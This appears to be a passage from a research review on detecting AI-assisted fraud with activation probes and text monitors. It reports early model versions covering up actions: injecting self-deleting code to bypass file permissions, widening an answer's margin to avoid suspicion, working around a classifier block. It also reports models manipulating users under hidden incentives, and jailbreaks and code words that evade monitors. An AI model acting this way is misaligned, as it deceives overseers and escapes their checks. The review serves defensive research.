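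Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and picked out features that matched a list of concepts, including deception and unsafe behaviour. It then sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those in which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. An automated system based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts. The researchers discarded groups in which the feature was active only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction, and they reviewed the most worrying of the rest by hand.

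In one flagged transcript, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched a file system for the criteria used to grade its work. The model was not trying to influence anybody at that point, so the label describes the feature only roughly.

Two cover-ups by early versions of the model are more informative. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it injected code into a configuration file, where the code would run with greater privileges. It designed the code to delete itself afterwards and gave a plausible technical reason, that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active as it did this. In the other, the model searched too broadly and accidentally found an answer it had been told not to look up. It submitted the answer and widened the margin of error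 to make the result look less suspicious. No worrying features were active during the accidental search, but features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active when the model chose the margin. Anthropic did not observe such cover-ups in the final version.

The self-removing code is the stronger case for reading activations, because the model's comment gave an innocent reason while the features pointed to concealment. But the model had also called its own plan "sneaky". In the other cover-up, the model wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a text monitor reading that reasoning could have caught it.

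A further example shows that an active concealment feature is not proof of bad intent. A safety classifier had blocked a risky setting in a script, and the model planned to leave the setting out and tell the user to add it later. Features for secrecy and evasion were active, although the text mentioned neither. Anthropic also used a tool that turns activations into short written descriptions, which suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic warns that the tool can invent details. If the features and the descriptions were both interpreted correctly, the features reflected the act of getting around a check and would have been active whether or not the model considered this wrong.

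A strong signal also does not mean that the model will misbehave. In one transcript, a model had hunted for login credentials. When Anthropic amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code in that transcript, the model often refused to continue. When Anthropic suppressed the feature, the model did the task by ordinary means. Both changes reduced the credential hunting. A high score in a fraud monitor might likewise appear just before a refusal, so an operator would have to check what the model wrote next.

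Adapting this method to fraud would also require a different filter. Anthropic's filter discarded transcripts resembling romance-baiting letters, in which an invented character usually manipulates someone, and pasted chats, which are manipulative text that the model is only reading. A fraud monitor would have to keep some of these transcripts and work out which letters were meant for real people. The system card also gives examples without a detection rate, so readers can't tell how many manipulative actions the features missed.

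One of Anthropic's staged tests involved covert persuasion on a sponsor's behalf. The system prompt told the model to work sponsored products into its cooking advice without disclosing the sponsorship. Written descriptions of the model's activations included "Evaluating an assistant's authenticity", though nothing in its replies suggested that it recognised a test. Anthropic found signs of test awareness, stated or unstated, in 7.6% of turns in its staged audits, but in only about 0.3% of turns in ordinary internal use. A probe trained on staged scams might therefore learn to detect the model's suspicion that it is being tested, which would probably be much rarer in real fraud.

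### Manipulative intent and belief change

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured manipulation separately from belief change, which matters because manipulation can fail and honest arguments can also persuade. In the study, 1,035 people talked to GPT-4o about an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The incentive was harmful in two of these, such as serving a company's commercial interests, and prosocial in the other two. Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

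Beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points, regardless of direction. The odds of a shift towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the model had a hidden harmful incentive.

Shen and colleagues then took prompts from existing systems for detecting manipulation, deception and persuasion, and had GPT-4o apply them to all the conversations. All but one of the scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs had moved (between −0.05 and 0.04). A general rating of persuasiveness had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. All of these detectors work from text, so the study does not show how well a probe would have done.

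Models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each participant's new rating, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual changes. But even GPT-4o, the best of the four, was typically off by about 20 points, while the error from predicting the average change for everyone would have been about 22.

Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that two versions of a model used manipulative cues at different rates in conversations about public policy, but did not differ significantly in how often they changed participants' beliefs or behaviour. The version whose system prompt asked for manipulative tactics used cues such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the version given only a covert goal. The researchers distinguish process harm, which manipulation does by undermining a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends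 on what the person then believes or does.

For a fraud monitor, the user's intent matters more than whether the message works. The monitor should flag a scam message even if the recipient ignores it, and should not flag a charity's honest appeal even if it raises a lot of money. A probe trained on successful and unsuccessful persuasion, like Jaipersaud and colleagues', therefore has the wrong labels for this job. It might still help investigators decide which of several suspected victims to contact first.

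People may also agree more easily on a hidden purpose than on what counts as manipulation. Two annotators rated 17 of Shen and colleagues' conversations. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which is similar to kappa), was 0.80 on how far the model had pursued a hidden incentive and 0.61 on how manipulative it had been. On 98 single turns, their agreement about the tactic was only 0.47. The samples are small, and the annotators probably knew which incentives the study used, whereas a moderator reviewing a real conversation would have to guess the purpose.

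### Combining persuasion with a second signal

Persuasion is usually legitimate, so even a perfect persuasion probe would flag every fundraising letter, job application and sales pitch. To be useful against fraud, it needs to be combined with at least one other signal. The obvious candidates are a false statement and a purpose hidden from the reader. The table shows which of the three signals a monitor would detect in each of five requests, assuming detection was perfect.

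| Request | Tries to persuade | Contains a falsehood | Hides its purpose from the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's honest appeal | yes | no | no |
| Wrong options for a multiple-choice quiz | no | yes | no |
| Invitation to a "quiet dinner" that is a surprise party | yes | yes | yes |
| Letter to the widow about a fund the user has invented | yes | yes | yes |
| Morning greeting to the widow, after the user has explained the scam | barely | no | yes |

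A falsehood signal separates the letter for the invented fund from the charity's appeal, and a persuasion signal separates that letter from the quiz options. As a hypothetical example, suppose a falsehood probe flags 70% of texts that contain a falsehood and 5% of truthful ones, a persuasion probe flags 90% of persuasive texts and 5% of others, and their errors are independent. Of 1,000 honest appeals, the falsehood probe alone would flag 50, and requiring both signals would lower that only to 45. Of 1,000 sets of quiz options, which contain false answers but don't try to persuade, the number flagged would fall from 700 to 35. The share of scam letters caught would fall from 70% to 63%.

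So the persuasion probe does almost nothing to keep honest persuaders from being flagged. It helps by filtering out harmless falsehoods that aren't meant to influence anyone. Whether that justifies the scams it causes the system to miss depends on how common such falsehoods are. The benefit would also shrink if both probes responded to the same thing, such as emotional language in fiction. Nobody appears to have tested the two probes together on scam messages.

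Results for related signals suggest that a combination would be hard to tune. *AgentDecept* describes separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation (evasive or ambiguous wording) in AI agents. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the falsification probe caught 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of neutral turns, it caught 18.9%. A detector that combined all three probes caught 35.9% at the 2% threshold, although it had a wider range of deception to find.

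Bajwa and Poesio faced a similar problem with sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false claim. Agreement is harmless when the user is right, just as persuasion is harmless when it is honest. They included agreement with correct users among the harmless training examples, where it made up 29% of the total. A probe that had learned only to detect agreement would misclassify those examples. The same approach could work for persuasion, using honest appeals as the harmless examples and dishonest ones as the harmful examples. This would produce a single probe for dishonest persuasion, with no need to combine two scores.

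Smith and colleagues point out that a model can state something false without trying to mislead anyone, and that a detector should respond only to statements the model represents as false. A fraudster may be able to evade such a detector by persuading the model that a false statement is true. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes models that answer a question correctly but get it wrong after reading a persuasive text. It traces the change to a few attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens influence the current one.

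A model may also manipulate without stating plain falsehoods. *CogManip* (2026) examines 13,000 samples of model behaviour for 15 manipulative strategies. Subtler strategies such as obscuring an issue appeared, but flat denial of facts never did, probably because safety training discourages it. "Tactical deception" was still among the most frequent strategies, so a deception signal could still help detect manipulation.

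*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents a chat interface that uses text alone to highlight manipulative wording in a chatbot's reply and name a possible hidden incentive behind it, such as keeping the user dependent on the chatbot. This might help someone talking to a manipulative chatbot, but when a fraudster uses a model to write to a victim, the warning would appear on the fraudster's screen rather than the victim's.

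A hidden purpose is also not always harmful. The surprise party is harmless, but its row in the table is identical to the invented fund's. Annotators in Shen and colleagues' study likewise gave high ratings for hidden incentives in the prosocial conditions. To distinguish the party from the fund, a monitor would need some measure of harm, such as harmfulness probes, though Karne found that these weakened when users softened their wording.

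The last row is the hardest for a probe that reads only the model's reply. The greeting contains no falsehood and hardly any persuasion, so only its hidden purpose could identify it as part of a scam. The user has explained the scam earlier in the conversation, so a text monitor could find it there. A probe would have to show that the model still connects the greeting with that plan, and the persuasion probes built so far do not test for this.

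## Probes already deployed against other kinds of misuse

Google and Anthropic already run probes on commercial models to detect misuse involving cyberattacks and weapons. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

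Both teams faced problems that a scam monitor would also face. The harmful part of a long conversation may be very short, and having a second language model check all the traffic is expensive. Harmful requests can also look much like innocent ones. Kramár and colleagues chose to study cyberattacks partly because security staff ask questions similar to an attacker's every day.

### From many token scores to one

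A linear probe gives each token a raw score, sₜ = w·xₜ + b, and a monitor has to combine these scores into one for the whole text. The deception probes described earlier mostly averaged them, which can hide a short lie in a long message.

The simplest alternative takes the highest score:

maximum = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ).

An attention probe learns a second direction, q, which determines how much each token counts:

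attention score = Σ aₜsₜ, where aₜ = e^(q·xₜ) / Σⱼ e^(q·xⱼ).

The weights aₜ add up to 1, so the result is still an average, but tokens with a high q·x dominate it. A rolling-window probe averages the scores over every run of k neighbouring tokens and takes the highest of these averages:

rolling score = maxᵢ (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁ + … + sᵢ₊ₖ₋₁) / k.

An invented example shows how the methods differ. A harmful request spans ten consecutive tokens that each score 4, and every other token scores −1. The monitor flags any text with a combined score above 0. In the attention probe, q·x is 3 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, so each harmful token counts about 20 times as much as an ordinary one. The table's last column covers a harmless text in which one stray token has a score of 5 and a q·x of 3.

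| Method | Request in a 20-token prompt | Same request in a 1,000-token prompt | Harmless 1,000-token prompt, one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | −0.95 | −0.99 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Attention-weighted | 3.76 | −0.16 | −0.88 |
| Rolling window of 10 | 4 | 4 | −0.4 |

In the longer prompt, the mean is (40 − 990)/1,000 = −0.95, because 990 ordinary tokens outweigh the ten harmful ones. Attention weighting slows this dilution but does not stop it. Adding ordinary tokens does not lower the maximum, but a single stray high-scoring token causes a false alarm. The rolling window classifies all three texts correctly, although a very long text contains so many windows that some will score high by chance.

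The best way to combine a probe's scores depends on how the evidence is spread through the text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as those about medical or investment advice. Of the six ways of combining scores they compared, attention weighting did best overall, narrowly ahead of the mean and of an average weighted by the scores themselves. Methods that relied on the highest-scoring part of the text generally did worse. The researchers suggest that judging the stakes often requires the context of the whole conversation.

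### A short attack in a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect cyberattack requests, which may be a single sentence in a huge input. They trained the probes on 1,928 short attacks and 41 attacks spread over several turns, with harmless prompts for contrast, and set the thresholds on separate short prompts. The test set also included kinds of input that were not in the training data. Some were whole code repositories, totaling up to about a million tokens, with the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Others were attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. No prompt appeared in more than one of the three sets.

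The researchers combined the error rates into one weighted figure, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The table compares four of their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to act as a text monitor.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long inputs flagged | Story attacks missed | Weighted error |
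|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The first two probes did reasonably well on short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones, as expected from dilution. Training on long inputs solved the problem but took 22 times as much compute. The rolling attention probe solved it with less compute, since it needed only short training examples. It computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and takes the highest average.

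Taking maxima can also produce many false positives. One variant sums 20 maxima, each along its own learned direction. It caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the ordinary long inputs.

The story attacks are more worrying for a scam monitor. The rolling attention probe missed 42.5% of them, about twice as many as Flash did. The researchers had checked that the model's answers were still harmful. This resembles Karne's finding that softer wording weakened the harm signal in Gemma more than it hindered the better text guards. Combining token scores in a better way can help recover a strong signal from a long text, but it doesn't help when the signal itself is weak.

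The weighting might not suit scams either. Few people ask harmless questions about hacking, so false alarms on them do Google little harm overall. The rolling attention probe flagged 6.7% of the short harmless questions, and Flash flagged 14.1%. A scam monitor would face harmless dating messages, sales letters and appeals for money instead. These are common, so a developer would have to give false alarms on them much more weight.

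### A probe across every layer of Claude

The Gemini probes used one layer, about halfway through the model. Cunningham and colleagues joined each token's activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into a single vector and trained a linear probe on it. Probes that used fewer layers did worse.

This probe also monitors the reply as Claude writes it, which creates a difficulty in training. Each training label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. If the penalty counted every token equally, it would push the probe to give that harmless opening a suspicious score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score z̄ₜ at each position, and weight the penalty there by

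weight = e^(z̄ₜ) / Σⱼ e^(z̄ⱼ).

If an exchange had only two positions, a harmless opening scored −2 and a harmful passage scored 3, the opening would get 0.7% of the weight and the passage 99.3%. The probe would therefore incur almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless. The weighting also penalizes false alarms heavily, because a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange gets most of the weight.

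The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They tested the classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons information out of a model. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded with the probe in place, which was lower than with a small text classifier and almost as low as with a larger one built on Claude Haiku 4.5.

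However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Averaging its scores with the Haiku classifier's gave the best results. The probe and the Haiku classifier tended to make different mistakes, whereas the two text classifiers agreed more closely with each other. This is some evidence that activations add information to a text monitor, at least for weapons.

Anthropic's older safeguards judged requests and replies separately. Attackers got around them by asking Claude to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the reply looked innocent by itself. The newer classifiers judge the reply together with the request. A scam monitor would need to do the same, because a morning greeting to a widow looks suspicious only when read with the user's explanation of the scam.

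### Cascades and their cost

All three teams use a cascade, in which a probe checks everything and passes some cases to a text monitor that uses more compute. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe's score. The system treats prompts below the lower threshold as harmless, flags those above the higher one, and has a language model decide the rest.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the second stage, this cascade sent it about 8% of cases. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much. An appendix gives the share as about 3%, which fits the cost better, because sending Flash 8% of prompts of average length would cost about a twelfth as much as sending it every prompt. The confidence intervals for most settings overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain. The saving is much clearer, since the probe alone costs less than one ten-thousandth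 as much as a language model.

In Anthropic's cascade, the probe passes on only the exchanges with high scores. For these, the system combines the raw scores of the probe and a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gave an innocent chemistry question a score of 2 and the classifier gave it −3, the final score would be 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a threshold of 0, the question would not be flagged, though it would have been on the probe's score alone.

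Anthropic ran this system alongside real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic for further checking, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal. The 0.05% was measured on this live traffic and is separate from the 0.1% the researchers used to set thresholds on WildChat. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation that a single large classifier would need to read all the traffic.

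People paid to attack the cascade made about 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. That rate, about 5 per million attempts, is the lowest of any system in the study, but a single discovery is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28 per million. An older Anthropic system had a rate of 19 per million, which falls within that range. The results show that the cascade takes far less compute, but they can't establish that it is harder to break.

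McKenzie and colleagues explain why probes need so much less computation. Llama-3.3-70B represents each token as 8,192 numbers, called activations, and an attention probe multiplies these by two sets of weights, which takes about 16,000 operations. A text monitor with eight billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, a million times as many. This comparison leaves out the computation that produces the activations, on the assumption that the monitored model is running anyway.

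### Accuracy on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental-health posts and conversations involving software tools. The attention probe's average AUROC was 0.916. Probes on smaller models did nearly as well, with 0.913 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B.

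The probe was about as good as a medium-sized text monitor, but Llama-3.3-70B did better when asked to judge the stakes. The researchers report its average AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, so it is unclear how much better it was. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best text monitor caught 55%.

The researchers conclude that a probe could serve as a first filter, with a false positive rate of perhaps 20% to 40%. The second stage would have to check at least a fifth of all harmless conversations, compared with the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe passed on. GPT-4o labelled the test data, and the researchers removed ambiguous cases, so real conversations would probably be harder to classify.

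The probe improved a lot after further training on 32 labelled examples from the kind of data it would have to classify. With more examples, it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. This is encouraging for scam detection, because a company may have only a few dozen confirmed cases of a new scheme. But the team did not give the text monitors the same extra training, which might have improved them too.

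### What carries over to social engineering

The engineering behind existing misuse probes is the easiest part to reuse for scams. A scam probe would need no more compute than a cyberattack probe, so a provider could run it on all traffic and send the unclear cases to a text monitor. It is much less certain that the probe would flag the right cases, because requests about weapons and hacking usually contain technical words that most people never use, and scam requests may not.

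Probes may rely too heavily on such words. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that probes for weapons requests often responded to a few technical terms and flagged harmless questions from biologists. They average the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows rather than using only the highest score, and they penalise uneven scores in harmless training examples. At a false positive rate of 1%, their probe caught about a third more harmful exchanges than earlier probes.

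The advantage did not extend to less technical material. He and colleagues measured performance with a version of AUROC that gives extra weight to low false positive rates. On biological weapons, their probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.2% and a fine-tuned text classifier 82.4%. On the general high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues' study, the probe scored 66.5% and the classifier 74.0%. The researchers blame the shorter conversations and the loose definition of "high-stakes". Social engineering is also hard to define, and many requests for help with it are short.

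McKenzie and colleagues' probe was overly sensitive to single words. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It also misclassified a prompt that called for "responsible money laundering". On the mental-health posts, their probes did worse than nearly all the text monitors, and the researchers could not explain why. This is discouraging for detecting romance baiting, which depends on emotional language.

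A high-stakes probe is also the wrong detector for fraud, even though its GPT-4o-written data include 362 examples about manipulative or undue influence. It could flag an honest adviser who writes to a widow about her savings and miss a fraudster who sends her a greeting, because the greeting appears trivial. A provider could still use the probe to select conversations about money for closer inspection, which might catch a scam in its last stage.

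The rolling-window methods for long inputs also depend on a short passage that reveals the attack, and there may not be one. If a worker pasted in weeks of chat with one instruction to bring up the fund, a rolling window could find the instruction. But the evidence of courtship fraud may consist of many weak hints, none of which stands out in any ten-token window. Detecting the fraud would then require combining evidence across turns, which the next section covers.

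Anthropic's training method has a related weakness. It lets the probe score the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, which makes sense when the danger lies in a recipe that comes later. In romance baiting, the friendly opening is a large part of the scam. To catch scams at this stage, a developer would have to train the probe to respond to the opening, and would then risk flagging real friendships.

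The Gemini study is also limited because its probes examined only the user's input. This may be enough when a fraudster types out the plan, but when the request is vague, the first clear falsehood may appear in the model's draft. Luikham's probe for spontaneous deception did poorly before the model began its answer. Kramár and colleagues list probes for the model's output as future work, and Anthropic's system shows that monitoring the output is practical.

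### Who can run a probe

No developer appears to have said publicly that it uses probes to detect fraud, scams or influence operations. Companies keep many details of their safeguards private, so such probes may exist, but there are no published results to judge them by.

Anthropic's publications suggest that it uses text monitors. In a 2026 post about the cyber safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists phishing that delivers malware among the uses its classifiers should block, but excludes "Fraud and scams, including social engineering without malware" from their scope. The safeguards would therefore cover an email that tricks the widow into installing spyware, but not one that persuades her to transfer her savings. Separate classifiers block some of the excluded topics, but the post does not specify which topics or how those classifiers work.

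Anthropic describes the policy-violation classifiers in its general safeguards as Claude models that are either prompted or fine-tuned for the task. It credits such classifiers, along with tools that summarise large numbers of conversations, with detecting the misuse cases it reported in March 2025. Neither description mentions probes.

Even an excellent scam probe would not detect a fraudster who runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download, such as Llama or Gemma) on private hardware, because only the model's operator has access to its activations. Two of the models that often complied in Heiding and Lermen's phishing test, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, are open-weight.

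Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which could run a probe on its servers. Providers could also run probes on models that customers fine-tune there. He et al. fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to understand simple ciphers, then tested a probe trained on the original model, without retraining it. The probe detected harmful requests written in cipher with an AUROC of up to 0.989. It worked poorly before the fine-tuning, when Llama could not decode the ciphers, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

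The scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed relied on ChatGPT, so a commercial provider could have monitored their conversations with a probe. If the probe led to bans, some would probably switch to open-weight models. They would then need suitable hardware or a host that didn't check how they used the models, which would raise their costs but not stop them.

A messaging company could try to cover this gap by running suspicious messages through its own model and probing the activations. But it would not have the fraudster's instructions, where the plan is most likely to appear. It would also have to pay to run the model, which would remove most of the probe's cost advantage over a text monitor.

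## Signals that build up over a conversation

A single message in a courtship scam may be only slightly more typical of fraud than of friendship. The message's likelihood ratio measures this difference as the chance that a fraudster would send it divided by the chance that an honest person would. If 12% of fraudsters and 10% of honest people ask a new friend whether they live alone, the question has a ratio of 1.2.

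A monitor that reads the whole conversation can multiply the ratios:

odds of fraud after n turns = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ.

This works only if the turns are independent, meaning that one turn does not help predict another, either among fraudsters or among honest people. The table assumes this independence, a ratio of 1.2 for each turn, and one fraudulent conversation in every 10,000.

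| Turns read | Highest ratio of any one message | Combined ratio | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 0.06% |
| 20 | 1.2 | 38 | 0.4% |
| 40 | 1.2 | about 1,470 | 13% |

A filter that flags any message with a ratio above 10 would never flag this conversation, however long it lasted, even though the combined ratio passes 10 at turn 13. Lowering the threshold to 1.2 would not help, because if one honest message in ten contained such a hint, more than 98% of honest 40-message conversations would be flagged. Taking the highest or average message score, as many probes do with token scores, would also miss the buildup, because neither grows as weak hints accumulate.

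But real turns are not independent. An affectionate person writes affectionate messages every day, so the fortieth greeting adds little evidence to the first few. If the 40 turns provide only as much evidence as five independent ones, the combined ratio is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, and the chance of fraud is still only 0.025%. A monitor that wrongly treated the turns as independent would calculate a ratio of 1,470 for an honest suitor too. To avoid this error, a developer would need examples of whole honest relationships and whole scams that show how much evidence each further message adds.

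### Early and late turns inside the model

An internal detector might not have to add up signals across turns if the model's activations already reflect what has built up. Husieva and Alvarez looked for this effect in three open models with seven to nine billion parameters, one each from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used jailbreaks (attempts to make a model produce content it would normally refuse) spread over up to ten turns.

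The researchers computed harmfulness directions from activations at the last token of the user's message, where Zhao and colleagues had found that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. They computed the directions from 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals on matching topics, and tested them on 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from another collection.

Husieva and Alvarez presented the conversations to each model in four ways:

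- the full history up to the current turn
- only the latest user message
- the original request after several turns of harmless filler
- the whole conversation packed into one user message.

With the full history, middle and late turns separated harmful conversations from harmless ones much better than early turns, which separated them only weakly. The improvement was clearest for directions learned from the last turns of conversations. The study plots its AUROCs without stating the values, so the exact size of the improvement is hard to determine.

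Removing the history generally weakened the signal. A late message such as "make the second one more urgent" may look like an ordinary editing request by itself. Its activations can reflect harm only if the model has drawn on the earlier turn that explains what "the second one" is. Packing the conversation into one message also tended to lower the AUROC, so the boundaries between turns seem to matter as well as the words.

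Directions learned from single prompts were less reliable than those learned from conversations. Husieva and Alvarez offer two explanations. Earlier turns may shift the current message's activations away from where a single-prompt direction would detect harm, or people may phrase things more indirectly in a long exchange, so that the direction fails even on the message alone. Removing the history made a difference, which suggests that the history itself matters, because removing it should have had little effect if phrasing were the main cause. A direction learned from prompts placed after harmless filler was also less stable, so matching the conversation's length does not solve the problem.

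These results are encouraging for a scam monitor, but the test was easy. The researchers chose the harmful goals that OpenAI's moderation filter rated most harmful, including spreading a phishing link disguised as a charity's donation page. The harmless goals included cooking a turkey in a roasting bag and finding the entry fees for the Grand Canyon, and none resembled an honest appeal for money. The researchers also suggest that late turns may simply state the harmful aim more openly, which would help a text monitor too. In romance baiting, the model that handles the early turns may never receive the late ones.

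The learned directions also differed between the three systems that generated the jailbreaks, and each direction usually worked best on conversations from the system it was learned from. A probe trained on one kind of scam might therefore miss another, even if both kinds produced a strong signal by the end.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found that as a conversation gets longer, a model's representation of its own reply can drift towards the region typical of harmless text. This is compatible with the rising signal, which Husieva and Alvarez measured on the user's message rather than the reply. A model may represent the latest request as part of a harmful exchange and still represent its answer as a natural continuation of a harmless one.

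The difference in training may also contribute. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probes on single exchanges and caution that the probes may have picked up some difference other than harmfulness. They studied five conversations in depth, with one model and a hardened version of it. If the drift also occurs in scams, a probe applied only to the drafts addressed to the widow could become less sensitive over the weeks. Applying it to the fraudster's instructions as well would reduce that risk.

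### When more context hides the signal

Adding history can also make detection worse. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector based on gradients, which describe how a model's weights would need to change to make a given reply more likely. The detector pairs the user's text with the start of a compliant reply, computes the gradient, and compares its direction with that of the average gradient for known unsafe prompts. The researchers ran it on 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and 2,000 real chats from WildChat, using only the users' messages. The table shows the AUROCs.

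| Text scored at one time | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One message, highest score kept | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Three messages in a row, highest score kept | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| All the user's messages together | 0.74 | 0.59 |

On Llama, the signal weakened as more text was scored together. The researchers attribute this to ordinary messages pulling the gradient away from the unsafe direction. The gap was wider in conversations with at least seven user messages, where scoring each message separately gave 0.86 and scoring them all together gave 0.74. On Qwen the order was reversed, but every setting performed close to chance.

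This need not contradict the rising signal that Husieva and Alvarez found. The gradient detector compares whole conversations with a reference learned from single prompts, and that kind of transfer also worked less well in Husieva and Alvarez's study. The detector also leaves out the model's replies. Sheta and colleagues tried a reference learned from conversations, which scored slightly lower than the original (0.75 against 0.78), but that pilot used only 20 harmful and 20 harmless conversations.

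The detector also failed on a second set of jailbreaks, which another model had generated. It could not distinguish these from real chats when it scored single messages, and when it scored three at a time, it usually ranked the jailbreaks as safer (an AUROC of 0.31). The harmful content tended to appear in the model's replies, which the detector did not read. A scam monitor that read only the fraudster's messages could fail in the same way.

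A detector can follow changes between turns instead of scoring a longer text. *NeuroFilter* (2026), a filter that protects private information handled by AI agents, tracks how a model's activations move from one turn to the next. This could help flag a conversation that shifts from gardening to investments. It seems less suited to 40 similar greetings, because each turn may change the activations very little.

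Another option is a recurrent probe, which carries a running memory from token to token. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report that their recurrent probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in agents' work, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages, and nobody has published a comparable collection for scams.

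### Text monitors that track the conversation

The same kind of running memory works on text. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, use one small network to turn each user message into a list of numbers and another to update a memory after every turn:

memoryₜ = (1 − zₜ) × memoryₜ₋₁ + zₜ × newₜ.

The network computes newₜ from the latest message and the old memory. The number zₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory newₜ replaces. Suppose zₜ stays at 0.1 and newₜ is always 1. The memory then rises from 0.1 after one turn to 0.41 after five and 0.99 after 40, so repeated weak hints add up. But if only the first message contained a hint, less than 2% of its effect would remain by turn 40. The real network recomputes zₜ for each message, so it can learn during training to keep important hints for longer.

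DeepContext caught 83% of 210 jailbreak conversations, and 86% of its flags were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.84, while the best of nine other systems scored 0.67. It raised its first flag after 4.2 turns on average. The researchers also gave four language-model monitors either the full history or just the last five turns. None did better with the full history, and the F1 score of Llama Guard 4 fell from 0.51 to 0.42. Giving a text monitor the whole conversation may therefore not be enough, although these four were fairly small and stronger models might do better.

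DeepContext may perform worse in practice than it did in testing. The researchers work for Highflame, the company behind it, and some of their test data came from the same sources as their training data, though the samples were different. The jailbreaks had a median of seven turns, compared with four for the 800 harmless conversations, so length may have helped to identify them. About one in five test conversations was a jailbreak. If only one in 1,000 were harmful, about 2% of flags would be correct at the same error rates. The longest test conversation had 49 turns, whereas the simulated romance-baiting dialogues of Gressel and colleagues had at least 210.

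In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) build the monitoring into the model that answers the user. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write an assessment of the whole conversation before each reply. The model lists any signs of manipulation, sets out an innocent and a hostile reading of what the user wants, and rates how plausible each one is from 1 to 10. It then decides whether to answer fully, answer cautiously or decline. Comparing the two ratings resembles computing a likelihood ratio, except that the ratings are the model's judgements and not measured frequencies.

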